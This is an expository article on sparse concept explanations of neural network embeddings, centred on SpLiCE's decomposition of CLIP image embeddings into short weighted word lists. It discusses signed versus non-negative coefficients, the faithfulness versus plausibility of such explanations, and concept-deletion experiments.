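# Faithfulness and plausibility in sparse concept explanations of neural representations

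## What a sparse concept decomposition is and what is asked of it

A neural network turns an image or a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is called the input's embedding, or representation, and the network starts from it in later steps such as labelling the input or finding similar pictures. A single number in the vector seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse concept decomposition makes the vector readable by approximating it as a weighted sum of a few other vectors that do have names. For example, the embedding of a holiday photograph might be approximated as 0.7 "dog" plus 0.4 "beach". Researchers use these decompositions to learn what a model detects in an input, to find biases in a dataset, and to edit a model by deleting a concept from its embeddings.

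A short list of concepts always leaves out some information. It can also include concepts that are not in the photograph, and it often fits the representation better when some concepts have negative weights, meaning they are subtracted. Researchers disagree about which of these defects matters most, and much of the disagreement is about whether to allow negative weights.

Much of the work on images uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which were trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to embed both in the same vector space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, raises the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs, and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. (Cosine similarity is the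 cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The trained model can then sort images into classes it never had labels for, which is called "zero-shot" classification. A user embeds the class names as text, and the model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. The shared space is useful for concept decomposition because the text embedding of "dog" is already a named vector in the same space as the images.

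### The problem in symbols

Let z be the embedding and let the columns of a matrix C be the concept vectors. C is the concept dictionary, which a researcher either fixes in advance from words or learns from data. A decomposition is a vector w of coefficients, one per concept, such that

z ≈ Cw = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

with few non-zero entries in w. The part left over, z − Cw, is the residual. Reconstruction quality is the closeness of Cw to z, which researchers measure either by cosine similarity or by the squared error ‖z − Cw‖². In a non-negative decomposition every coefficient is zero or positive, so concepts can only be added. A signed decomposition allows subtraction too.

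Dictionaries usually hold many more concepts than the embedding has dimensions. With signed coefficients, there are then infinitely many ways to reproduce z exactly, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, review when that choice is unique. If μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different concept vectors of length 1, then an exact decomposition with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero coefficients is the sparsest one, and standard algorithms will find it. Word vectors overlap too much for this guarantee to help. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.6, the bound falls to 1.33, so the guarantee covers only lists of one word. Tighter conditions exist, but for realistic dictionaries it is safest to assume that several short lists fit about equally well.

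### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the dictionary holds only dog = (1, 0) and beach = (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the embedding z = (0.8, −0.6). Signed coefficients fit it exactly:

1.25 dog − 0.75 beach = (1.25 − 0.45, −0.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

If concepts can only be added, beach cannot improve the fit, because any positive amount of it moves the sum up, while z lies below the horizontal axis. The best non-negative fit is 0.8 dog, which leaves a residual of (0, −0.6) and has a cosine of 0.8 with z.

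The inner product of z with beach is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the image is neutral with respect to beach, and "−0.75 beach" does not mean that it is the opposite of a beach. The coefficient is negative because the two concepts overlap. Their cosine is 0.6, so 1.25 dog contributes 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 in the beach direction, and the −0.75 beach term cancels it. A concept's coefficient therefore depends on the other concepts in the list as well as on the input.

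Adding a third vector, (0, −1), to the dictionary makes the non-negative fit exact, with z equal to 0.8 dog plus 0.6 of the new vector. The fit is the same whatever the new vector is called. If it is called "indoors", the list describes a dog indoors, and a person looking at the picture may well agree. If it is called "chimney" and the picture has no chimney, the list misleads the reader despite the perfect reconstruction, because it includes an absent concept with a coefficient nearly as large as the dog's. When subtraction is banned, the list therefore either leaves out the downward part of z or assigns it to another vector that happens to point downward, whatever its name.

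### Finding the coefficients

Searching through all short lists for the best one is hopeless with thousands of concepts, so practical methods take shortcuts. The lasso replaces the count of non-zero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, ‖w‖₁, and minimises

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

This problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. The penalty λ sets small coefficients to zero and shrinks the rest. In the two-concept example with λ = 0.2, the signed lasso gives 0.75 dog − 0.25 beach, with a cosine of 0.95, and the non-negative lasso gives 0.6 dog. At λ = 0.3, the signed lasso also drops beach, and both versions give 0.5 dog. A strong enough penalty therefore removes the negative beach term without a non-negativity constraint, but it worsens reconstruction as much as the constraint does.

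Greedy matching pursuit selects the concept with the largest inner product with z, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a set number of steps. The orthogonal variant refits all the chosen coefficients after each step. In the example it selects dog first (inner product 0.8), which leaves (0, −0.6). The signed version then selects beach, whose inner product with the remainder is −0.48, and refits the coefficients to 1.25 for dog and −0.75 for beach. The non-negative version finds no positive match and stops. If chimney, (0, −1), is also in the dictionary, its inner product with the remainder is 0.6, so even the signed version selects it instead of beach. The signed lasso also selects chimney, because the coefficients 0.8 and 0.6 have a smaller sum of absolute values than 1.25 and −0.75.

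A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the dictionary and the coefficients together. Its encoder computes the coefficients w = f(Wz + b), where f sets most entries to zero. Usually f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the coefficients are non-negative; AbsTopK is an autoencoder that also allows negative coefficients. The decoder reconstructs z as a weighted sum of learned vectors, usually plus a constant. Training on many embeddings adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error while keeping w sparse. After training, a single pass through the encoder gives the coefficients for an input, with no separate optimisation. The learned vectors have no names, so somebody has to name them later by looking at which inputs give each vector a high coefficient.

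Learned dictionaries are also not unique. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation give very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. Reconstruction error therefore cannot show which dictionary is meaningful.

### Subtraction under another name

The vectors that non-negative sums can reach form what Rocchi and colleagues call the concept cone. For dog and beach, it is the wedge between the two arrows, from 0 to about 53 degrees. The embedding z lies outside the wedge, at about −37 degrees, and the nearest point on the wedge's edge is 0.8 dog. Adding the vector (0, −1) widens the wedge to include z.

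One way of widening it always works. Papyan and colleagues split the coefficients into their positive part w⁺ and the size of their negative part w⁻, so that w = w⁺ − w⁻ and both parts are non-negative. Then

Cw = Cw⁺ + (−C)w⁻,

which is a non-negative decomposition over the doubled dictionary [C, −C]. In the example it reads 1.25 dog + 0.75 (−beach), where −beach is the vector (−0.6, −0.8). The number of non-zero coefficients stays the same, and so does the sum of their absolute values. The lasso gains nothing from using a concept and its negative at once, because it could cut both by the same amount, keep the reconstruction and pay a smaller penalty. A signed lasso over C and a non-negative lasso over [C, −C] are therefore the same problem with the same solutions.

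The dispute over signs is therefore partly about which vectors can have names. In the example, the vectors for "indoors" and "minus beach" have a cosine of 0.8, so they point in similar directions. Someone who accepts "indoors" as a concept but rejects "minus beach" is objecting to its lack of a settled meaning rather than to the geometry. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, ask what the opposite of "tiger" would be, and report that even real antonyms such as "day" and "night" are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space. A large enough dictionary of positive words may contain one whose vector points close to minus beach, but that word may not suit the picture.

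A wide cone of arbitrary vectors can also reach almost any direction, even if the vectors mean nothing. Rocchi and colleagues took concept directions that a network had learned from human labels and measured how much of them the cone of a sparse autoencoder could reproduce. For a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a trained autoencoder's cone covered 17 percent, while a randomly initialised autoencoder's cone covered 87 percent. Yet the trained autoencoder's coefficients predicted the human-labelled concepts better, explaining 71 percent of the variance compared with 32 percent for the random one.

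### Where the preference for non-negative codes comes from

The idea that codes should be non-negative predates CLIP and began with a different kind of data. In *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002), Hoyer objected that features in ordinary sparse coding can cancel each other out, which conflicts with the intuition that parts add up to a whole. He took this point from Lee and Seung, whose earlier non-negative method had split pictures of faces into lips, noses and eyes. Hoyer added a sparsity penalty and tested it on simulated 3 × 3 pixel images built from ten features, six single bars and four double bars. His method recovered all ten features. The version without the penalty never did, because a double bar is the sum of two single bars, so separate features for double bars don't improve the reconstruction.

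Hoyer's data, dictionary and codes were all non-negative. Pixel intensities cannot be negative, so it is natural to describe an image as a sum of parts. Embeddings usually have negative entries, so this argument applies to them only by analogy.

The ban on negative values carried over through work on word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned dense word vectors into much longer ones, for instance from 300 numbers to 3,000, with over 90 percent zeros. They made a signed version and a non-negative version, and justified the second by citing Hoyer and several papers that link non-negativity to interpretability. They tested interpretability with a "word intrusion" task, in which a judge sees the four words that score highest on one dimension plus one that scores low, and has to spot the odd one out. Accuracy rose from 57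 percent on the dense vectors to 71 percent on the sparse ones. The sparse vectors in that test were signed, so the result is evidence for sparsity but doesn't show whether banning negative values helps.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) defends the ban on negative coefficients by appealing to how people describe things. People asked to describe Pittsburgh might mention erratic weather and large bridges, but nobody mentions that the Statue of Liberty isn't there. This supports non-negative lists as a form of description, but leaves open whether a model stores its information that way. Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, with coefficients confined to the range from 0 to 1. On the intrusion task, their codes scored 68 and 75 percent, depending on the starting vectors, against 28 and 42 percent for codes made with the method of Faruqui and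 colleagues. The paper describes both sets of codes as non-negative, so sign cannot explain the gap. The settings with the most coherent dimensions had high reconstruction loss, so Subramanian and colleagues had to cap the loss before choosing among settings.

Templeton's *Word Equations* (2020) is the closest precursor of the image work because its dictionary consists of 3,000 named words, plus a handful of vectors for grammatical properties. The coefficients can be positive or negative. These codes scored 80 percent on word intrusion, and the older codes of Faruqui and colleagues scored 77 percent in the same test. The older codes had scored 71 percent in Faruqui and colleagues' own test and as little as 28 percent in the SPINE comparison, so scores from different versions of the task are not comparable. Judges see the highest-scoring words on each dimension and are asked what unites them,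 so a good score shows that the positive coefficients make sense but doesn't test the meaning of the negative ones. Templeton's printed examples give some reason to worry about the negative coefficients. The code for "tornado" includes 0.72 hurricane and 0.28 typhoon, but also −0.1 ports and −0.097 opium. Some of its positive entries are strange too, such as +0.23 tractor and +0.052 tape.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

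Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two requirements that papers on explanation often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. A concept list is plausible to the extent that it matches what people would say about the input. Faithfulness is harder to define, and in work on concept decompositions the word refers to at least three different properties.

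The easiest requirement to measure is how closely the reconstruction matches the original representation, using cosine similarity or squared error. Both measures weight every direction in the space equally, including directions that don't affect what the model does next.

A reconstruction can preserve a classifier's predictions even when its cosine with the original embedding is low. A classifier that uses only the first number of the embedding gives the same output for 0.8 dog as for z, although the cosine is only 0.8. One that uses only the second number receives 0 instead of −0.6 and may well give a different output. CLIP's zero-shot classifier compares an image with a limited set of class names, so errors at right angles to the embeddings of all those names cannot change the class it predicts. This helps to explain how SpLiCE, which writes an image embedding as a short list of words,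 could keep much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy while its cosine with the original stayed low. How much accuracy survives depends on the task. When Templeton rebuilt dense word vectors from lists of about 20 entries, accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 85 to 83 percent, while accuracy on word analogies fell from 88 to 33 percent.

Those figures are accuracies, which compare predictions with human labels. A better measure of faithfulness is prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which the reconstruction and the original get the same prediction. Two classifiers that are each right 80 percent of the time can disagree on 40 percent of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness, because such labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do.

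Even perfect agreement does not show that the model uses the concepts in the list. Agreement is evidence about reasoning only if models with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much of the literature but do not themselves endorse. In the two-dimensional example, both 1.25 dog − 0.75 beach and 0.8 dog + 0.6 indoors equal z exactly, so both preserve every prediction of every classifier. Deleting "dog" leaves (−0.45, −0.6) from the first list and (0, −0.6) from the second. For a classifier that uses the first number, the two lists therefore imply different contributions from "dog", and no measurement of the reconstruction can determine which is right. Causal use is a claim about what happens when something changes, so testing it requires an intervention on the embedding or the input.

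Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to pass such tests completely, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. In a sparse list of concepts, the lost information is the residual. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, than look for a counterexample that proves it unfaithful.

They are stricter about keeping human judgement out. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. The danger is greatest when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending with a convincing account of it, and takes the account for the model's actual reasons. Implausible concept lists cause as much trouble. If a list includes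 "chimney" for a picture without one, the decomposition may be at fault, because the reconstruction required a vector in roughly that direction and the dictionary had no better one. But CLIP may also have placed the picture near its vector for "chimney", in which case the list accurately reports the model's mistake. Nobody can tell which happened by looking at the picture.

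## SpLiCE: writing an image embedding as a short list of words

SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), presented by Bhalla and colleagues at NeurIPS 2024, turns a CLIP image embedding into a short list of English words and phrases with positive coefficients. It needs a CLIP model and a vocabulary, but no training or concept labels. One example is a photograph from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday pictures with human-written captions. The caption describes a knife stabbing an orange with a sad face. The SpLiCE list starts with "vitamin c" (0.10), "oranges" (0.08) and "fresh orange" (0.06), followed by "depression" and "unhappy" (0.04 each), and "food background" and "macro shot" (0.03 each). Most of these fit the picture, but the knife is not among the seven largest entries.

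### Building the dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. They filtered out unsafe material and ranked the remaining single words and two-word phrases by frequency. They then removed near-duplicates, so that no two entries had text embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding had a similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds little to its parts. The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most common remaining words and the 5,000 most common remaining phrases. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector of 512 numbers, so the dictionary has about 29 concepts per dimension.

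The vocabulary is broad so that one dictionary can serve any task. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with concepts that a language model had generated for earlier methods, both accuracy and cosine similarity fell.

### Centring images and words

CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, but their embeddings still occupy separate regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap. In MSCOCO, the average cosine similarity is around 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but near zero between an image and a caption. This gap is a serious obstacle for SpLiCE because a positive sum of text vectors stays inside the cone of the text vectors and cannot reach the image embeddings.

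Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract a separate average from each side. Let σ rescale a vector to length 1, and let tᵢ be the text embedding of the i-th dictionary entry. The quantities that enter the decomposition are

z = σ(z_img − μ_img) and cᵢ = σ(tᵢ − μ_con),

where μ_img is the average image embedding over the MSCOCO training set and μ_con is the average over the dictionary. After centring, the average cosine is zero among images, among texts and between the two.

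### Finding the list and returning to CLIP's space

The ideal list would be the shortest whose sum has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with z, for some small ε. SpLiCE approximates it by applying the non-negative lasso to z and the matrix C of centred concept vectors. A penalty λ of around 0.2 to 0.3 gives lists of 5 to 20 entries on most datasets. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 entries. They cite research in which people coped best with explanations of fewer than 32 concepts and described objects with up to 20 properties.

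The penalty also affects the coefficients of the concepts that stay in the list. At the lasso's solution, every chosen concept has an inner product of λ with the residual z − Cw, so some of the "oranges" direction remains in the residual even though "oranges" is in the list. Refitting the chosen coefficients without the penalty, while keeping them non-negative, could raise the cosine without adding a word, but SpLiCE uses the lasso's coefficients unchanged.

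The shrinkage explains why the coefficients look so small. The seven entries for the orange add up to 0.38, so their sum can be at most 0.38 long, while z has length 1. To return to CLIP's original space, Bhalla and colleagues rescale Cw to length 1, add the image average back and rescale again:

ẑ_img = σ(σ(Cw) + μ_img).

The inner rescaling matters for classification. A class with text embedding t gets a score proportional to σ(Cw)·t + μ_img·t, and the μ_img·t term does not depend on the image. If Cw stayed short, this term would dominate and push all images towards the same few classes.

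Adding the average back also raises the cosine with the original embedding. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is the squared length of their mean, so an average of 0.3 implies that μ_img has a length of about 0.55. An empty list, which returns only the image average, would already have an average cosine of about 0.55 with the originals. Cosines measured before this step therefore can't be compared with those measured after it.

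### When such a list exists

Bhalla and colleagues give conditions under which an image embedding is exactly a sparse non-negative sum of word embeddings. They imagine that the world produces an image from two ingredients. One is a vector ω, whose entries record how prominent each concept is and are never negative. The other is a random vector ε for everything non-semantic, such as camera orientation and lighting in images or the choice between synonyms in text. The same ω and ε can also produce a caption. The conditions are:

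1. Sparsity: every image and text involves only a few concepts, so ω has few non-zero entries.
2. Invariance: CLIP's embedding depends on ω and not on ε.
3. Linearity: the embedding is a linear function of ω.
4. Alignment: an image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

The proof from these conditions starts by writing ω as a sum of single concepts, ω = Σ ωᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ stands for concept i alone. By invariance and linearity, the image embedding is the sum of the embeddings of single-concept images, each weighted by ωᵢ. By alignment, the text embedding tᵢ of concept i can replace the embedding of its image. The proof also needs a fifth assumption, that the text for a single concept is just its word. Therefore z_img = Σ ωᵢtᵢ. The coefficients are the concept prominences, and they are sparse because ω is.

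Bhalla and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions and do not claim that they hold exactly. Even if the conditions did hold, the proof shows only that a good list exists. A solver might still return a different list that fits as well, since vocabulary entries such as "oranges" and "fresh orange" overlap. The proof also assumes that ω has no negative entries, so it gives no reason for banning negative coefficients.

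Centring complicates that assumption. Suppose the conditions hold and ω̄ᵢ is the average prominence of concept i across the images. Then μ_img = Σ ω̄ᵢtᵢ, and the centred embedding, before rescaling, is

z_img − μ_img = Σ (ωᵢ − ω̄ᵢ)tᵢ.

After the image embeddings are centred, the correct coefficient for a concept is negative if the concept is less prominent in the picture than on average, even if no coefficient was negative before centring. For example, if half the pictures in a collection show people, with a prominence of 1, the average is 0.5, so an empty beach gets −0.5 for "person". Centring the word vectors too only adds a multiple of their common average.

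Centring the image embeddings does little harm if their average contains almost no concepts. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by decomposing the average itself, and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup". They concluded that centring removes little besides the information that an image is a photograph. However, their check also used a short list of words with non-negative weights, so it would miss whatever such lists generally miss.

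### How linear CLIP is

Bhalla and colleagues consider linearity the most important condition and tested it in a toy setting. They placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, then embedded the composite and both originals. For texts, they joined two captions end to end. They then looked for the two weights that best rebuilt the composite's embedding from the embeddings of its parts.

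For ImageNet pictures, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the rebuilt embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one. Results were nearly the same for CIFAR100, which has small images in 100 classes, and MIT States, which shows objects in different conditions. The match was closer for MSCOCO captions, with weights of 0.59 and 0.47 and a cosine similarity of 0.88. The embedding of two things together is therefore roughly the average of their separate embeddings.

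The cosine of 0.76 is well above what a shared image average would produce. If the two images were unrelated to the composite and every pair of embeddings had a cosine of 0.3, the best fit would reach 0.37. But a cosine of 0.76 also means that the two images account for only 58 percent of the composite's squared length. Some of the shortfall may come from the odd layout and the shrunken pictures, which would be failures of invariance rather than linearity. The experiment supports an approximate version of the conditions, but fitting an embedding with two complete image embeddings is far easier than fitting it with twenty words.

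### Accuracy survives and cosine does not

For the main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They compared the word dictionary with three others of the same size: one made of random directions, one learned from image embeddings, and one learned from text embeddings. The word dictionary came close to CLIP on zero-shot classification and clearly beat the other three, but its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embedding in cosine similarity than those built from random directions.

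A random dictionary is a strong baseline. By a rough calculation, the best of 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.18 with any given vector, and a combination of twenty well-chosen ones can reach about 0.7. If image embeddings really were sums of a few dictionary words, the word dictionary would reach nearly 1, far above the random one. A tie between the two dictionaries therefore means that the conditions are far from met for at least part of the embedding.

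The table below gives the zero-shot accuracy of SpLiCE and CLIP on four further datasets, with SpLiCE using 20 to 35 words per image. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the range in which prediction agreement between SpLiCE and CLIP must lie.

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
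| STL10 (ten object classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.91 |

Bhalla and colleagues call the drop minor, which is fair for three of the datasets. On VOC 2007, however, SpLiCE scores nine points below their own run of CLIP and matches only the lower CLIP score of 0.83 reported in the original CLIP paper.

The agreement column shows that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar answers on a hard task. On SUN397 the accuracies differ by one point, but SpLiCE and CLIP could still give different answers for two thirds of the images. On STL10 both are nearly always right, so they must nearly always agree. Bhalla and colleagues did not report agreement, but Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) later retested the method in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* and measured only 51 percent agreement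 on ImageNet.

Longer lists restore the accuracy. With 512 non-zero coefficients, as many as the embedding has dimensions, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet (both 0.552) and outscored it on MIT States (0.474 against 0.469) and CIFAR100 (0.768 against 0.750). A perfect copy of the embedding would have scored the same as the original, so even at this length the reconstruction changed the prediction for at least 1.8 percent of the CIFAR100 images. Nobody can take in a list of 512 words, so the result concerns the dictionary's capacity more than its use as an explanation.

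Very short lists also do well on some tests. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, on CLIP embeddings and applied them to SpLiCE reconstructions. On CIFAR100, the probe scored 0.96 with three words per image and 0.97 with the full embedding. On MIT States, it scored 0.883 with either four words or the full embedding. Passing a test that requires only three or four words is weak evidence that the rest of the embedding contains no information.

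On CIFAR100, cutting the vocabulary from 10,000 to 5,000 words left the cosine similarity the same but lowered zero-shot accuracy. The information that separates the classes therefore accounts for only a small part of the embedding's norm, and losing it barely changes the squared error.

### Is the lost part noise?

Bhalla and colleagues explain the split by saying that CLIP encodes both the semantics of an image and non-semantic "noise". Their invariance condition fails because the embedding depends on ε as well as ω. A dictionary of words captures the semantic part and misses the rest, so cosine similarity is poor while accuracy on semantic tasks stays high.

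At a similar cosine, words preserve more accuracy than random directions do, so the words must capture something relevant to the classes. But they may still leave out information that matters to meaning. The class names are text vectors like those in the dictionary, so zero-shot classification mostly tests the directions the dictionary covers best. The residual might encode the number of objects, their positions or who is doing what to whom, and omitting this information would rarely affect classification accuracy.

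Explaining the residual as non-semantic also risks being circular. Bhalla and colleagues define a concept as a unit of meaning that one or two words can express. If "semantic" means "expressible in the dictionary", the residual is non-semantic by definition, and the explanation provides no information about CLIP. It becomes a claim about CLIP only if noise is defined separately, for example as the camera angle and lighting in their theoretical model.

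On that definition, their own results count against the explanation. The list for the orange includes "macro shot", and the list for a foal on a beach includes "blackandwhite bw" with a coefficient of 0.08, the second largest. Bhalla and colleagues take these entries as signs that CLIP encodes perspective, lighting and colour. So invariance does fail, but the dictionary has words for some of the factors that it was supposed to miss. The original dictionary also missed semantic information, including the species of some animals. Many ImageNet classes are species without a short common name, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly.

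Some of the loss arises because twenty words are few for 512 dimensions and because the lasso shrinks the coefficients of the words it keeps. Requiring nonnegative coefficients seems to matter less, since allowing negative ones improved the cosine similarity only slightly.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, reject the benign reading and say that SpLiCE loses a substantial portion of the embedding's information. They support this with a theorem about fixed dictionaries. Suppose the embeddings are exact combinations of k true concepts, with the coefficients in a matrix Z*, and any approximation of those concepts by combinations of the dictionary's vectors has an error of at least δ. Then the total reconstruction error is at least σₖ(Z*)·δ, where σₖ(Z*) is the k-th largest singular value of Z* and measures how strongly even the weakest concept appears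 in the data. The theorem is correct but probably gives no useful bound for SpLiCE. The theorem doesn't limit the number or sign of the coefficients, and 15,000 word vectors would normally span all 512 dimensions. In that case, combinations of them can reproduce any concept exactly, so δ and the lower bound on the error are both zero.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They learned a small set of concepts from the image embeddings using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They then rotated these directions so that each image depends strongly on only a few of them. With comparable numbers of concepts, the reconstructions had a much higher cosine than SpLiCE's. The comparison is uneven, because SpLiCE picks different words for each image, while the learned concepts are shared by all images and can have negative coefficients.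 Still, it shows that a few directions common to many images can capture part of what the words miss, so that part is not noise in the sense of random variation peculiar to each image. The experiment doesn't show whether those directions stand for lighting, layout or something with a meaning.

Some of the residual may also be specific to images. Peirone and colleagues argue that image and text embeddings have different geometries, which would prevent any sum of text vectors from fully rebuilding an image embedding. Subtracting the average embedding from each set brings their centres together but does not change their shapes. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* offers a modality score that could help investigate this by measuring whether a learned concept is used mostly by image embeddings or by text embeddings. If the residual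 consisted mainly of image-only concepts, it could hold plenty of visual content for which the text encoder has no matching direction.

Direct evidence for the noise explanation would require tests of the residual itself. If the explanation is right, photographing the same objects under different lights and from different angles should change the residual but not the word list. A classifier trained only on residuals should do no better than chance at recognising species, actions or spatial relations. Swapping the residuals of two images should not hurt performance on tasks that depend on meaning. Bhalla and colleagues report none of these tests, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

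### Checking the words against datasets and deleting them

The lists have also revealed patterns in datasets that people could confirm by looking at the images. In CIFAR100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". Bhalla and colleagues checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. In ImageNet, "lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images of monarchs include purple flowers. These checks show that lists averaged over many images can reflect what the images contain, but they don't show how CLIP uses that information.

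Bhalla and colleagues tested deleting a concept from the SpLiCE representations of images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for attributes such as gender and glasses. They set the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and ran zero-shot classification again. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for glasses but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. With CLIP's original embeddings, accuracy was 0.91 for glasses and 0.98 for gender. The accuracy of a linear probe on the SpLiCE coefficients fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender.

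Unlike preserved accuracy, this evidence comes from an intervention with a specific prediction about which task should get worse. If the information about glasses had been spread over dozens of unrelated words, removing two would have changed little. If those two words had also carried much of the information about gender, both scores would have dropped.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, though. Removing a word with coefficient w and vector c lowers the score of a class with text vector t in proportion to w(c·t). When the deleted word and the class name are both about glasses, c·t is large, so the score is bound to fall. The experiment also altered the reconstruction, which already lacked the residual, so it shows how a classifier responds to SpLiCE's version of the image. To test CLIP's own embedding, one would subtract the glasses component from the original embedding, keep the residual,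 and check whether the classifier still recognised glasses. If it did, the residual or the other words must also carry that information.

A second intervention used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue because most training pictures of landbirds have land behind them. The lists showed this bias, with "bamboo" averaging a coefficient of 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds in the training images. A linear probe correctly classified only 48 percent of waterbirds on land. After Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest", "forest" and every phrase containing "forest", it correctly classified 60 percent, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98 to 97 percent. The probe had evidently relied on those words, but because its input was SpLiCE's representation, it could hardly have relied on anything outside the dictionary.

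Learned concepts allow the same kind of edit. When Zhao and colleagues removed background concepts from their own decomposition of Waterbirds, zero-shot accuracy on the worst-performing group was 61 percent, compared with 38 percent for the unedited CLIP embeddings. Researchers still use SpLiCE without interventions. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies it to text prompts before and after an optimiser tunes them for a task and compares the coefficients, but does not test whether changing a concept would change a prediction.

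## What happened when SpLiCE was allowed negative coefficients

SpLiCE finds its words with a lasso that permits only positive coefficients. To test the effect of that constraint, Bhalla and colleagues also ran the method with negative coefficients allowed. This only marginally increased the cosine similarity between the reconstructions and the original embeddings. The resulting word lists matched human captions less well, because the concepts with negative coefficients were often not in the image.

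Allowing negative coefficients seems to add little and make the concept lists worse, but this may be a weaker case for banning them than it looks. The gain was probably small largely because of how SpLiCE prepares its dictionary, and the caption score could have fallen even if every negative coefficient had been right.

### Why subtraction added so little

Part of the reason is that SpLiCE centres its word vectors. Let ℓᵢ be the length of the i-th centred vector before rescaling and cᵢ the vector after it. Centred vectors add up to zero, so

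ℓ₁c₁ + ℓ₂c₂ + … + ℓₙcₙ = 0, and therefore −c₁ = (ℓ₂c₂ + … + ℓₙcₙ)/ℓ₁.

After centring, the negative of any word is thus a positive sum of all the other words. If there were no limit on list length, positive coefficients could reproduce every signed decomposition exactly, though some lists would be longer, by thousands of words in this construction. Excluding negative coefficients would matter much more without centring, because the original text vectors all lie in one cone and their negatives lie outside it.

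SpLiCE's concept lists are short in practice, so requiring nonnegative coefficients could still hurt reconstruction. Allowing negative coefficients doubles the number of directions from 15,000 to 30,000. By a rough calculation for random directions in 512 dimensions, this raises the cosine similarity of the best match by only about 4 percent. Word vectors are not random, but a large dictionary leaves little room for improvement whether or not negative coefficients are meaningful.

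The lasso penalty also removes small negative coefficients. Under SpLiCE's theoretical conditions, a concept that appears in 2 percent of pictures, with a prominence of 1, would get a coefficient of about −0.02 after centring when it is absent, and a penalty of 0.2 would set that to zero. Only very common concepts, such as "person", could have negative coefficients large enough to survive the penalty. The marginal gain from allowing negative coefficients was found with a large, centred dictionary and a strong penalty, so it may not hold for other dictionaries.

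### Scoring a list against a caption

Bhalla and colleagues measured the match with captions by a Hausdorff distance, which compares two sets of points. Here one set, A, contains every concept with a non-zero coefficient, and the other, B, contains the words of the caption. Given a distance d between single words, such as one minus the cosine of their embeddings, the standard definition is

H(A, B) = max{ max over a in A of min over b in B of d(a, b), max over b in B of min over a in A of d(a, b) }.

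The metric is the largest distance from any concept to its nearest caption word, or from any caption word to its nearest concept. A small value means that every listed concept is close to some caption word and that the list covers every caption word.

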